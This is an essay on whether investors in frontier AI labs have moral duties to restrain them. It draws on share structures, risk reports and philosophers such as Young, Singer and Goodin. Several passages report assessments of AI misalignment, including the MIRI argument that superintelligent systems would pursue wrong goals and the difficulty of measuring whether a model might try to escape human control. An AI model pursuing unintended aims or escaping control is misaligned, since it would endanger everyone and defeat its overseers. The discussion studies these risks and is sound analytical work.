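# Does the power to restrain an AI lab create duties for its investors?

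## Who funds frontier AI labs, and why ability might matter

Frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training and running these models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and a lab without a rich parent company pays for much of it with investors' money.

All investors in a frontier AI lab get a claim on its future value. Some can also vote on who runs the company, send someone to board meetings, block certain decisions, or stop selling the lab its computing power. Others have little influence over what the lab does.

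The difference matters because many researchers, including some inside the labs, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If an investor could get a lab to hold back a dangerous model, does that power create a duty to use it? Philosophers disagree about whether the ability to prevent a harm can create a duty, and the answer for AI investors also depends on company law, supply contracts and the size of the risk.

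### How a lab raises money

A young lab sells new shares to private investors in a series of funding rounds. These investors include venture capital funds, state investment funds and large technology companies. Some instead lend the lab money through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. Once the lab is large enough, it can hold an initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares.

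Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, by Zvi Mowshowitz's count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). In November it reportedly priced its IPO at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Arab News, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its own offering, probably until 2027.

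Buying a lab's shares does not always fund the lab. In its IPO prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic offered new shares alongside shares that existing holders wanted to sell, and warned that it would receive nothing from the holders' sales. Someone who buys later on the stock exchange also pays the previous owner, so two people can hold identical shares even though only one of them has given the lab money.

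### What investors can get besides a claim on profits

A control right is a formal power over a company, such as a vote, a veto or the right to appoint a director. The table lists the common ones alongside non-voting shares and supply contracts, which carry no such power.

| Arrangement | What the holder can do | What the holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Voting share | Vote on directors and on major changes such as a merger | Run the company, or outvote a larger holder |
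| Non-voting share | Collect the same profits as a voting shareholder | Vote, except where the law requires it |
| Board seat | Choose a member of the body that hires the chief executive and approves big plans | Order that director to put the investor ahead of the company |
| Observer seat | Send someone to board meetings to listen, read the papers and usually speak | Vote |
| Veto | Block decisions on a list agreed in advance, such as a sale of the company | Block anything off the list, or make the company do something |
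| Supply contract | Reprice, limit or end sales of chips or data-centre capacity, within the contract's terms | Vote, or walk away early without breaking the contract |

Investors usually negotiate vetoes to protect their money. These tend to cover decisions such as taking on new debt or creating new classes of shares, so even extensive vetoes may be no use against the release of a dangerous model. A supply contract can matter more. It gives the supplier no formal say in the lab's decisions, but it can give the supplier leverage, which is the ability to change what another organisation does through one's relationship with it.

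Anthropic's share structure shows that investors' votes and influence can differ widely. The company has five classes of common stock but offers only one, Class A, to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares have the same economic rights but no vote, and Anthropic describes their holders as mainly strategic business partners. A member of the public with one Class A share therefore has more votes than a technology giant with a billion Class N shares.

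That ranking is not credible. A share price of $83 and a valuation of $1.5 trillion imply about 18 billion shares, and $10,000 buys 120 of them. Even if every Class A holder voted together, they would lose to the founders on general matters, because the founders' jointly owned company holds a special share carrying 50.1% of those votes. A separate trust elects most of the directors. According to the investment-data firm PitchBook (2026), Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest equity investors and the companies with which it does the most revenue-earning business. PitchBook's analysts warned that a retreat by either would hurt Anthropic's sales and its ownership base at the same time. A partner in that position can expect Anthropic to listen to it even if it has no votes.

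A definition of the powerful investor must therefore include more than control rights. A *strategic backer* is an investor that can influence a lab through something besides money, such as board rights, vetoes, or control of computing supply. A *passive funder* supplies money but has little or no individual ability to influence the lab.

Many investors fall between these extremes. A pension fund with 1% of a lab can probably get a meeting with the chief executive. A small venture fund with an observer seat may know a great deal about the lab but have no vote on its decisions. An investor's power can also change. A chip supplier loses leverage once the lab finds another source, and Anthropic's non-voting shares generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an outsider.

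### The harm in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause or enable harm on a vast scale, with mass death or a permanent loss of human control at the extreme. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed three routes to such harm: misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend; automated research, where AI systems take over the work of building their successors and progress outruns anyone's ability to manage it; and help with chemical or biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February.

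A company's rating of its own product needs an outside check, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, provided one in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was also light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

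METR also reviewed Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from that model's misalignment was "very low but not negligible", but added that its reviewers would have been less sure if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use can't provide that reassurance for a model that a lab keeps to itself, such as one covered by Anthropic's August assessment. In November, METR reviewed the August report a second time, this time with access to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

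Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, are far more pessimistic. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability in every field) with anything like present methods, the expected result is human extinction. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and they expect superintelligent systems to pursue goals and those goals to be the wrong ones.

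METR's reviewers judged models that existed in July 2026, while the MIRI researchers are forecasting systems that nobody has built. Because the two judgements are mostly about different systems, it is possible to accept both, and some people inside the labs come close to doing so. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. If today's risk is low because models have limited ability, investors should be concerned about the risk from the models their money will pay for next.

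No one can put a firm number on the risk from AI. Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and she thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even some months ahead. Expert guesses vary widely, even those from the same person. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance of human extinction within 20 years as a reasonable figure, and elsewhere putting the existential threat above 50%.

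### Capacity

The catastrophe has not happened and may never happen, so any duty to prevent it is a duty to make it less likely. An investor's power is likewise a power to change probabilities, called *capacity* here. It is the chance that the lab holds back if the investor makes the best effort available, minus the chance that it holds back without that effort.

capacity = P(restraint | best effort) − P(restraint | no effort)

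With invented figures for a strategic backer: 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15.

An investor's capacity to restrain a lab excludes any restraint that would have happened without the investor. Labs sometimes restrain themselves, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a run of incidents. Where a lab would have stopped anyway, even an investor with an absolute veto has a capacity of zero. The same can happen when several investors hold power at once. If either of two suppliers could halt a project and one of them is certain to do it, the other adds nothing by joining in. Small shareholders each have a capacity close to zero, but a few million of them together might have a good deal.

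An investor's capacity to restrain a lab also doesn't measure how much restraint would reduce harm. Suppose restraint would cut the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. An investor with a capacity of 0.15 could then expect to lower that chance by 0.15 percentage points. If a rival lab would release an equally dangerous model a month later, restraint might not lower the chance at all, whatever the investor's capacity.

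### What ability could have to do with duty

People who say that powerful investors are "more responsible" may mean that power is the *ground* of their responsibility, the fact that makes them responsible at all. They may instead mean that power is a *scaling factor*, which makes an existing responsibility larger or smaller without creating it. For example, a parent has to feed a child because of being its parent, and the parent's income affects how much that duty demands. On most views, a stranger does not take over the duty by being richer than the parent.

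Investors might have a duty because they contributed to the risk, for example by supplying money or computing power. The duty might instead come from a role they accepted, a continuing relationship with the lab, or their power over it. If power only affects how strong an existing duty is, an investor with no other basis for a duty has none. If power can create a duty by itself, anyone who holds a veto has a duty, however they got the veto.

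Someone can have a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to make things better from now on, without being to blame for anything. Someone can also fail in that duty and have an excuse, such as ignorance. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down, so a member of the public who relied on it has a better excuse than a company with an observer in the boardroom. When the duty is to lower a probability, the outcome doesn't settle who deserves blame. A backer who pressed a lab hard and lost the argument may have done everything required, and the absence of a disaster doesn't excuse one who kept quiet.

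Philosophers usually trace the principle that "ought implies can" to Immanuel Kant. Under this principle, a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it, so a passive funder who cannot stop a lab has no duty to stop it. But the funder can still vote, write a letter or sell its stake, and may have a duty to do one of those.

The converse, "can implies ought", does not follow, and it is plainly false, since people can do countless things that they have no duty to do. A narrower version worth debating is that whoever can prevent something terrible without unreasonable sacrifice ought to do so. Someone carrying the only antidote to a stranger's snakebite seems obliged to hand it over. But a hacker who could disable a lab's data centre also has the ability to act, and few people would say that the hacker therefore has a duty to do it. Defenders of the narrower version can reply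 that breaking in has drawbacks and dangers of its own. Critics answer that the hacker has no standing to interfere, and that being able to interfere does not provide it.

There are four main positions on whether the ability to restrain a lab creates duties. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young held that people who take part in the processes that produce an injustice share a responsibility to change them, and that a participant's power helps determine what that responsibility requires. Others hold that being able to prevent a grave harm without an unacceptable sacrifice is enough to give someone a duty-based reason to prevent it. On this view, a billionaire with no stake in any lab, who could buy a small one and close down a dangerous project, would have such a reason to do so. Their opponents say that ability creates a duty only when combined with something else, such as a contribution,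 a promise or a role, so neither the billionaire nor a backer with a veto has a duty from ability alone. An intermediate view is that leverage creates duties only for those already connected to the harm, which would include a cloud company that supplies the lab but not the billionaire.

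## Young's view: taking part creates the duty and power shapes it

Iris Marion Young, who taught political science at the University of Chicago, developed her account of responsibility by thinking about the garment industry. In the 1990s, campaigners in North America began asking shoppers, universities and retailers to take responsibility for conditions in garment factories, many of them overseas. A common reply was that the factories' owners were to blame. Young agreed that the owners often deserved blame, but she thought the campaigners were also right to ask this of others, and that ordinary ideas about blame could not explain why.

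### The sweatshop case

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes clothing factories where most of the workers are women and girls, some of them 13 or 14. In busy seasons they work 10 to 16 hours a day, often for less than the legal minimum wage, and anyone who tries to organise a union risks being fired or beaten. The shops that sell the clothes rarely own the factories. In one supply chain, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought from a US importer, which sent its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, who divided the work among smaller factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

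A factory owner at the bottom of such a chain can say that higher wages would put the factory out of business, because competitors would undercut it. Young took this defence seriously. The owner has little power, and the exporters who demand low prices are under pressure from the big brands.

She called the result a *structural injustice*. By her definition, this occurs when the combined effect of many people's actions systematically threatens large groups with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while also giving others power or plenty. Nobody has to intend it, and most of those involved are pursuing their own goals and following accepted rules.

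### Liability and social connection

People usually assign responsibility using what Young calls the *liability model*. They look for someone whose actions helped cause the harm, who acted voluntarily, and who knew enough about the situation. Young still applied this model to factory managers who break labour law and to governments that let them. But she worried that searching for culprits tends to clear everyone else, including most people in the garment trade.

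She therefore added the *social connection model*, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the processes behind a structural injustice has a responsibility to help remedy it. In the full version of *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) lists five features that distinguish this model from liability.

| Feature | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Not isolating | Finding the culprits usually clears everyone else | A guilty factory manager does not clear the brand or the shopper |
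| Judging background conditions | Normal business is acceptable, and the wrong is a departure from it | Normal business may be the problem, such as job shortages that keep workers compliant |
| More forward-looking | The harm is over, and the aim is mainly to punish or compensate | The harm continues, and the aim is mainly to change what produces it |
| Shared | Each culprit answers for a separate act | Each participant is partly responsible, and nobody can isolate their own part |
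| Met only through collective action | A culprit can pay compensation alone | Participants must join with others to change the process |

The last feature fits shoppers better than strategic backers. One shopper's boycott changes nothing in a factory, whereas a chip supplier acting alone might be able to stop a lab's next training run. But Young observed that when a sweatshop closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere. If the same is true of AI labs, even a powerful backer needs the backers of rival labs, or a government, to act too. The usual answer to the factory owner's defence is a legal minimum for wages and conditions, so that decent employers need not fear cheaper rivals. A backer could do something similar by supporting safety rules that bind every lab.

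Young also distinguished a responsibility from a duty in the narrow sense. Such a duty specifies an action, and whoever performs that action has fulfilled the duty. In her Lindley Lecture at the University of Kansas, *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) explains that a responsibility instead sets a result to aim for and leaves people to judge how to pursue it. It is still an obligation. An investor that votes for every safety resolution, knowing that all of them will fail, has not met its responsibility if a private conversation with the chief executive would have worked.

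### Four ways of deciding how much to do

Most people take part in more injustices than they could work on. In a 2004 lecture, summarised in Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), Young offered four parameters for reasoning about "where to put one's energies": power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

Power is the capacity to influence the processes that produce an injustice. Young argued in the Lindley Lecture that people who cannot respond to every injustice should concentrate on those where they have the most influence. In the garment trade, a shopper can put pressure on a local store, while a global brand can deal with the factory owners directly. The brand has this influence because it places the orders, even if it doesn't own the factories. A cloud company that supplies a lab is in much the same position, so Young's power parameter covers leverage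 as well as control rights. Some control rights, such as a veto over a lab's sale, count for less under this parameter unless the holder can trade them for influence over how labs compete.

Privilege is how much someone benefits from the injustice. McKeown (2022), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a middle-class shopper, who can buy ethically made clothes more easily than a working-class one can. Young thought people who benefit have special responsibilities because they can adapt to change without serious hardship, but she did not mean that they were to blame. On this measure, a strategic backer's responsibility depends on how well it could bear the cost of a slower lab. A technology giant could probably survive losing its whole stake, but a small venture fund with most of its money in one lab might not. People without power can also be privileged, such as a rich investor whose shares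 carry no vote.

Interest is what someone stands to gain from change. Garment workers have the strongest interest in ending sweatshops, and Young held that they share the responsibility for doing so. She also had a practical reason for including them, since they know what happens inside the factories. She cited research finding that employer-run monitoring schemes often fail, or even hurt workers, when they leave the workers out.

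The comparison with AI is awkward here because shareholders in a clothing brand don't work in its factories, while a lab's backers would suffer in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. A backer therefore has a strong interest in preventing one, even if it also has a financial interest in the work that might cause it. The general public has at least as much to lose but lacks the inside knowledge that factory workers have. Lab employees have more of it, so a backer following Young's advice would want to hear from them as well as from management.

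Collective ability is access to organisations that can already mobilise people. Cities and universities were useful to the anti-sweatshop movement because they buy clothing in bulk. In April 2003, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour conditions. A strategic backer often has such access too. It may know a lab's other investors, sit with them at board meetings and belong to the same trade associations. It would then be responsible for bringing them together as well as for using its own influence. A pension fund with a small stake may have little power over a lab but a good deal of collective ability, since it represents thousands of members and knows other funds.

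### Participation as the ground, power as the scaling factor

Young's list in the Lindley Lecture was different. It included connection and left out collective ability. Dropping connection makes sense if connection settles who is responsible in the first place, while the other parameters help decide what each responsible person should do. Mattias Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), reads her mature view in this way, as a pair of principles:

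- **Limiting principle:** someone shares a forward-looking responsibility to challenge a process that produces injustice if and only if they take part in it.
- **Allocative principle:** what a participant should do depends, roughly, on the power, privilege, interest and collective ability that come with their position in the process.

On this reading, taking part makes someone responsible, and having more power makes the responsibility more demanding. Suppose a cloud company that supplies a lab, a teacher with ten of the lab's shares and a billionaire with no stake all learn that the lab is about to release a dangerous model. The company and the teacher both have a responsibility to do something about it, but the company's is much more demanding because it has more power. The billionaire has no such responsibility, even if they could stop the release with one phone call.

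Gunnemyr rejects that last result, arguing that capacity can itself create responsibility. He also finds it odd that capacity should matter most in deciding what people must do and be irrelevant to who must do it. In Mara Marin's *Structural Responsibility*, people have the power to transform a structure because of their place within it, which suggests a partial answer. This describes most strategic backers well. A veto or a supply contract exists only because its holder made a deal with the lab, so the holder's power comes from taking part. The billionaire with a decisive phone call is unusual in having power without taking part.

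Passive funders clearly fall under the limiting principle, since Young counted the shareholders of clothing companies as participants in the garment industry. Owning non-voting shares would not exempt anyone. But Young never defined participation precisely, and Gunnemyr points out that she didn't say whether shareholders lose their responsibility when they sell. If selling ends it, a backer could escape responsibility by selling its stake to someone who cares less about safety. Otherwise, Young's account would need an explanation of what still connects a former shareholder to the lab.

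Gunnemyr also denies that taking part is always enough to create a responsibility. Some garment workers would lose their livelihoods if they spoke out, and it seems wrong to say they are failing in a responsibility. His amended version exempts participants who have no reasonable opportunity to act. It also treats the responsibility as *pro tanto*, meaning it has weight but stronger obligations can outweigh it. Among passive funders, the exemption might cover a worker whose pension scheme holds a small stake in a lab through an index fund and offers no say in how the fund votes, but it would be harder to extend to someone who receives a ballot every year and throws it away.

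### Whether the AI race fits the model

For Young, a structure consists of connected social positions, the rules and resources that go with them, and the lasting effects of past actions. In her housing examples, highways and railways built long ago limit where people can live now. Structures often produce results that nobody wanted.

Competition among AI labs fits this description quite well. A lab needs investors' money to buy computing power, investors provide it in the hope of a leading model, and a lab that falls behind may struggle to raise its next round. Earlier commitments also limit later choices. A lab that has promised to buy vast amounts of computing power, as Anthropic has, depends on continued growth to pay for it. A lab executive who says that slowing down would only let a less careful rival win is making the factory owner's argument. The argument is less convincing from a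 lab, because many of the factories Young had in mind were close to insolvency, while a company as valuable as Anthropic usually has more choice.

It is less clear that imposing a *risk* of catastrophe is a structural injustice. Young's definition supports calling it one, since it requires only a systematic threat. Her main example outside the garment trade is Sandy, a single mother who can't find a flat she can afford near her job. Young argues that Sandy suffers an injustice while she is still only at risk of homelessness. Jonathan Wolff's definition mentions risk explicitly. As Browne and McKeown (2024) summarise it in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, it requires a social structure, something that keeps the structure in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and an identifiable reason for calling that harm unjust.

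The last of these is the difficulty. Sweatshops hurt some people and enrich others, while human extinction would kill everyone, including investors, and equal exposure to death doesn't look much like domination. But a lab's backers chose the risk and own the profits, while most of the people exposed to it never agreed to it and own no shares. If there is an injustice, it lies in that arrangement. Defenders of the labs can reply that the public also gains, for instance through better medicine, and that societies accept many risks without everyone's consent. That reply works better for modest risks than for a 10% chance of extinction. Even if it succeeds, Young holds participants responsible because they help to keep a harmful process going, and that reason does not seem to depend on whether the harm falls unequally.

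Someone might also object that AI doesn't need Young's model because there are so few labs. She proposed it for cases where nobody can trace particular harms to particular people. If an AI model from a known lab helped someone build a biological weapon, investigators could probably identify the lab, and perhaps the executives who approved the release. In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection, Jude Browne treats untraceability as a possible defining feature of structural injustice. On that view, a reckless release would be an ordinary wrong with an identifiable culprit.

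That seems right about the release, but it leaves out the competition that made the release attractive. Investors, customers, suppliers and governments all contribute to that competition, and punishing one lab would not end it. On Young's view, the lab can be liable for the release while the other participants still share responsibility for the competition. Liability also doesn't require a disaster. A lab that released a model without adequate testing could be at fault, just as a drunk driver is at fault before hitting anyone. A backer that pushed for the early release would share the fault, while a shareholder who knew nothing about it would have only the forward-looking responsibility that comes with taking part.

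### When the most powerful gain most from speed

Young knew that her parameters could conflict. She remarked in the Lindley Lecture that the people with the most interest in keeping an unjust structure are often those with the most power to change it. Amazon and Google, for example, are both investors in Anthropic and its business partners, so they could lose revenue now and share value later if it paused training for long. Such investors have a clear incentive to put commercial gain first, but it would take evidence to show how far they do.

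This conflict doesn't reduce a backer's responsibility, which grows with its power and its ability to absorb losses. Young's interest parameter gives extra responsibility to people who would gain from change, and doesn't reduce it for those who would lose. But the people with the most responsibility are also the least likely to act. Young's solution was for people with less power to press the powerful to do their part. A passive funder might therefore press a strategic backer as well as the lab. Anyone who owns shares in Amazon, for instance, could ask its management what it has done to make Anthropic safer.

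In *Responsibility and ignorance*, Clarissa Rile Hayward criticises Young's emphasis on changing how privileged people understand their responsibilities. Writing about racial injustice, Hayward argues that privileged people have motives for remaining ignorant, and that disruptive politics is crucial because it interrupts that ignorance. A backer's executives also have a motive not to look closely at evidence that would make their investment seem reckless. If Hayward's argument applies to them too, a strike by lab staff or an organised boycott of a share sale might achieve more than polite pressure such as another letter.

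Young also doesn't weight the parameters, and she gives no formula for comparing a backer that has great leverage over a lab but little money to spare with a rich backer that has no leverage. She offered the parameters as guidance for people thinking about their own position, so they are much more useful to a backer deciding where to direct its effort than to an outsider judging whether the backer has done enough.

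### Whether Young was wrong to leave out blame

Young kept blame out of the social connection model partly because she thought blame was counterproductive. People who feel accused look for someone else to accuse, and in a structural injustice they can always find someone. She even thought retail executives were right to be indignant when activists seemed to blame them for factory conditions. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagreed in her foreword to Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*. According to Gunnemyr, she argued that someone who puts off a responsibility for too long may deserve blame for the delay.

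Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli (2013) develop a similar criticism in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. Suppose a backer with an observer seat learns in 2027 that a lab's safeguards are failing, and does nothing. If responsibility is only forward-looking, the backer owes no more in 2029 than it would have owed after two years of trying to help. Barry and Ferracioli find this inconsistent, because the backer had weighty reasons to act, yet ignoring them seems to make no difference to what it owes. They also think it unfair to excuse people for lacking a capacity they themselves wasted. A backer could, for example, give up its board seat in exchange for cheaper shares and then claim to be too weak to act. Finally, they ask why anyone would make an effort now if they knew inaction would be forgiven later.

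Gunnemyr sets out a good reply for Young, who can accept that people deserve blame for neglecting a responsibility while denying that the responsibility came from blame. A new chief executive who inherits a company in financial trouble did nothing to cause it, but will be at fault for ignoring it. Young already said that people who fail to act "can and should be criticized", though Gunnemyr finds her distinction between criticism and blame underdeveloped. But victims are participants too, and the philosopher Carol Gould had complained that Young came close to blaming them for their own situation. If Young accepted the reply, she could no longer answer Gould by saying that her model blames nobody. She would need something like Gunnemyr's exemption for people without a reasonable opportunity to act. This would make little difference to the duties of investors, since few strategic backers could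 plausibly claim the exemption.

Barry and Ferracioli also argue that Young gave up on liability too soon. She assumed that people are liable only if the harm would have been smaller, or would not have happened, without them. They reply that if two people each light a fire big enough to burn down a house, and the fires join, both are liable even though either fire would have destroyed it alone. Similarly, other buyers are often waiting to fund a successful AI lab, so an investor who says "someone else would have bought the shares" may be right and still have contributed to whatever the lab does with the money.

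In their version, people are liable to bear the burdens of reform if they help to sustain unjust rules, can find out which reforms would help, and can act without great sacrifice. If AI competition is unjust, many strategic backers would meet those conditions, but many small shareholders might not, because they have little causal influence or no practical way to learn what would help. Liability can therefore also place more of the burden on the powerful, but it is still based on their contribution to the unjust rules, with the ability to act as a further condition.

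Barry and Ferracioli dispute Young's claim that blame puts people off. They think that blaming Nike by name made it easier for campaigners to mobilise ordinary shoppers. This is only one case, but Young offers no systematic evidence for her claim either. Both could be right about different audiences, since an accusation that makes a company defensive may also get its customers' attention.

### McKeown on what the powerful could change

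The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks Young paid too little attention to power. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?*, she divides structural injustices by what powerful agents could do about them. An injustice is *pure* if nobody intended it, could foresee it or can remedy it. It is *avoidable* if it is foreseeable and powerful agents could remedy it but fail to. It is *deliberate* if powerful agents keep it going because they benefit.

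McKeown doubts that any pure cases exist. Young presented housing shortages as the product of many people's mostly decent behaviour, but McKeown classes them as avoidable because landlords could charge less and governments could intervene. She cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond's finding that a legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86% of cases. She calls sweatshops deliberate because the big clothing companies lobby to keep labour cheap and write weak codes of conduct for themselves. She holds that in avoidable and deliberate cases, the powerful agents bear moral responsibility and may deserve blame. Young would ask both the brand and the shopper to help change the industry without blaming either for its structure, whereas McKeown would blame the brand.

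This disagreement matters for AI because a strategic backer is more like the brand than the shopper. The danger is foreseeable, since labs publish reports about it. If backers could substantially reduce it and choose not to, it is avoidable in McKeown's sense and they can be blamed. A backer that threatened to withhold computing power unless a lab skipped its safety tests would be a clear deliberate case.

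It is harder to tell whether backers have the capacity that an avoidable injustice requires. A landlord who lowers the rent helps a tenant at once, whatever other landlords do, but a backer that slows one lab may achieve nothing if the lab's rivals carry on. McKeown answers a general version of this worry by arguing that structures make some choices burdensome without forcing anyone to act a certain way. That answers a backer who says restraint is too burdensome, but not one who says it would be useless. The fair criticism of that second backer would be that it never tried to get others to act with it.

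Under McKeown's account, passive funders also have ways to act. She borrows the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's idea that one person's power over another depends on the cooperation of third parties. A teacher's grades matter to a student only because parents, universities and employers take them seriously. Similarly, a lab's founders and largest backers depend on many smaller investors who buy shares and accept the terms. Those investors can withdraw their support or organise to create a rival source of power, as workers do in a trade union.

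Young comes close to treating power as a ground of responsibility when she condemns the powerful for failing to use a capacity they have. However, the powerful agents in her examples are landlords, governments and clothing companies, and all of them already occupy a position in the structure they could change. Her argument can support blaming a backer that could have restrained a lab and did nothing, but it does not establish that the billionaire with no stake would have done wrong by not making the phone call.

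## The view that being able to prevent harm is enough

Some philosophers think a billionaire has a duty to make a phone call if it would probably prevent something terrible and require almost no sacrifice. On this view, being able to prevent the harm is enough to create the duty, even if the billionaire owns no part of the AI lab and did nothing to create the danger.

### Singer's drowning child

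Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for this view in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), an essay about refugees starving in East Bengal. He imagined someone walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy their clothes. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should pull the child out, even though the passer-by didn't push the child in, isn't the child's parent and has made no promise to anyone.

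Singer thought this reaction rested on a general principle. If it is "in our power to prevent something bad from happening", and we can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", then "we ought, morally, to do it". The political theorist David Miller quotes this wording in a later article, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*.

Singer's clause about sacrifice is demanding. Nobody has to drown to save someone else, but a rich person must give up a large sum unless the money would otherwise do a comparable amount of good. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a milder principle, which applies only when the sacrifice is slight or at most moderate. A technology giant that could stop a catastrophe by giving up a little revenue would have a duty under either principle. A small venture fund that would go bankrupt might have no duty under Scanlon's principle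 but probably would under Singer's, because a bankruptcy is far less bad than a catastrophe.

The passer-by is nearly certain to save the child, whereas a backer can only change the odds of a catastrophe. In the invented example given earlier, a backer with a capacity of 0.15 could lower those odds by 0.15 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reduction would save 12 million lives on average. A passer-by might reasonably decide not to wade in for a 1-in-670 chance of saving one child, but the same chance matters a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. If a rival lab would release an equally dangerous model anyway, the backer might not be able to lower the risk at all, and would then have no such duty.

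Singer denied that distance or the presence of other people weakens the duty. If ten adults stand around the pond and nobody moves, each of them should still wade in. An investor therefore couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that other investors were doing nothing.

Miller accepts the duty to save the child but rejects Singer's explanation of it. Suppose the passer-by is hurrying to catch a weekly plane to run a famine relief operation that will stall without them. Miller thinks they must still save the child, even if more people die as a result. If so, the duty can't simply be to prevent as much harm as possible. He thinks it arises from a direct physical encounter and gives the victim a right to be rescued, which other people may enforce. For example, someone on a beach who can't swim may threaten to throw a reluctant swimmer's expensive camera into the sea to make them attempt a rescue.

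No backer meets the future victims of an AI catastrophe in this way, so on Miller's account backers owe them no duty of rescue. But he grants that anyone who can help someone in need always has some reason to do so. He also thinks closeness matters partly because a nearby victim often depends on one particular rescuer. A distant victim occasionally does too, for example when the operator of the only drone in the area spots a stranger in danger. Miller leaves room for a duty in that case, and a backer with the only veto over a dangerous release is in a similar position.

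He also keeps the duty narrow because a duty to prevent harm anywhere could take over a person's life. That worry is weaker for strategic backers, because few investors will hold a decisive veto over a dangerous AI model, and those who do won't have to use it often.

### Goodin's argument from vulnerability

Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) starts with more familiar duties than Singer's duty to strangers, namely the special duties people have to their children, patients, clients and friends. Many philosophers explain these as duties people took on voluntarily. Goodin thought this explanation left too much out, since parents have duties even to a child they never planned. He argued that in all these cases, one person's welfare depends heavily on what another person does.

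He concluded that people have a special responsibility to protect anyone whose interests are vulnerable to their choices, and that this responsibility grows with how much their choices can affect those interests. The passer-by has a duty for the same reason as the parent, because at that moment the child's life depends on them. Hugh LaFollette and Larry May make the related claim in *Suffer the Little Children* that people who can help are responsible to the world's starving children.

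Goodin's account helps explain why a duty would fall on one particular backer. A child drowning in front of a single adult is highly vulnerable to that adult, but much less vulnerable to any one of a crowd of competent swimmers. Similarly, the public is highly vulnerable to a backer with the only effective veto. If two suppliers could each halt a project and one of them is certain to do it, the public is hardly vulnerable to the other.

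Investors who could restrain a lab only by acting together would still have a duty to start talking to each other. Goodin held that when people are vulnerable to a group, its members have a responsibility to organise themselves and carry out a plan. He also thought that some kinds of dependence should not exist, especially those that let the stronger party exploit the weaker. A public whose safety depends on an investor's conscience is in a bad position even if the investor behaves well. An investor who accepted Goodin's view would therefore support laws that made its own veto unnecessary.

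Vulnerability doesn't always create a duty. A fan may be miserable unless a famous singer answers their letters, but the singer has no duty to write back. Goodin's defenders can limit the principle to vital interests, such as staying alive, and an AI catastrophe would threaten those.

### Miller's capacity principle

Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) asks who should put a bad situation right when several people or organisations could. He calls the responsibility to do so *remedial responsibility*. Brooks's *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* explains that Miller developed the idea mainly to decide which countries should relieve suffering abroad. Miller starts from the claim, which Brooks quotes, that it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so somebody has to be responsible for relieving it.

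One answer is the *capacity principle*, which assigns responsibility for remedying a harm according to how able each agent is to remedy it. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, gives the example of the strongest swimmer on the beach, who seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. The principle has practical appeal because it gives the job to whoever is most likely to succeed.

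Miller objected that the principle conflates how effective a rescuer would be with how much the rescue would burden them. If the strongest swimmer is terrified of the water and someone almost as strong is perfectly calm, it isn't obvious that the strongest swimmer should go. Ballivian replies that fear reduces capacity only if it makes the rescue less likely to succeed. On this view, two people who are equally likely to save the child have the same capacity and equally strong obligations, even if one will be sore the next day or ruin their work clothes.

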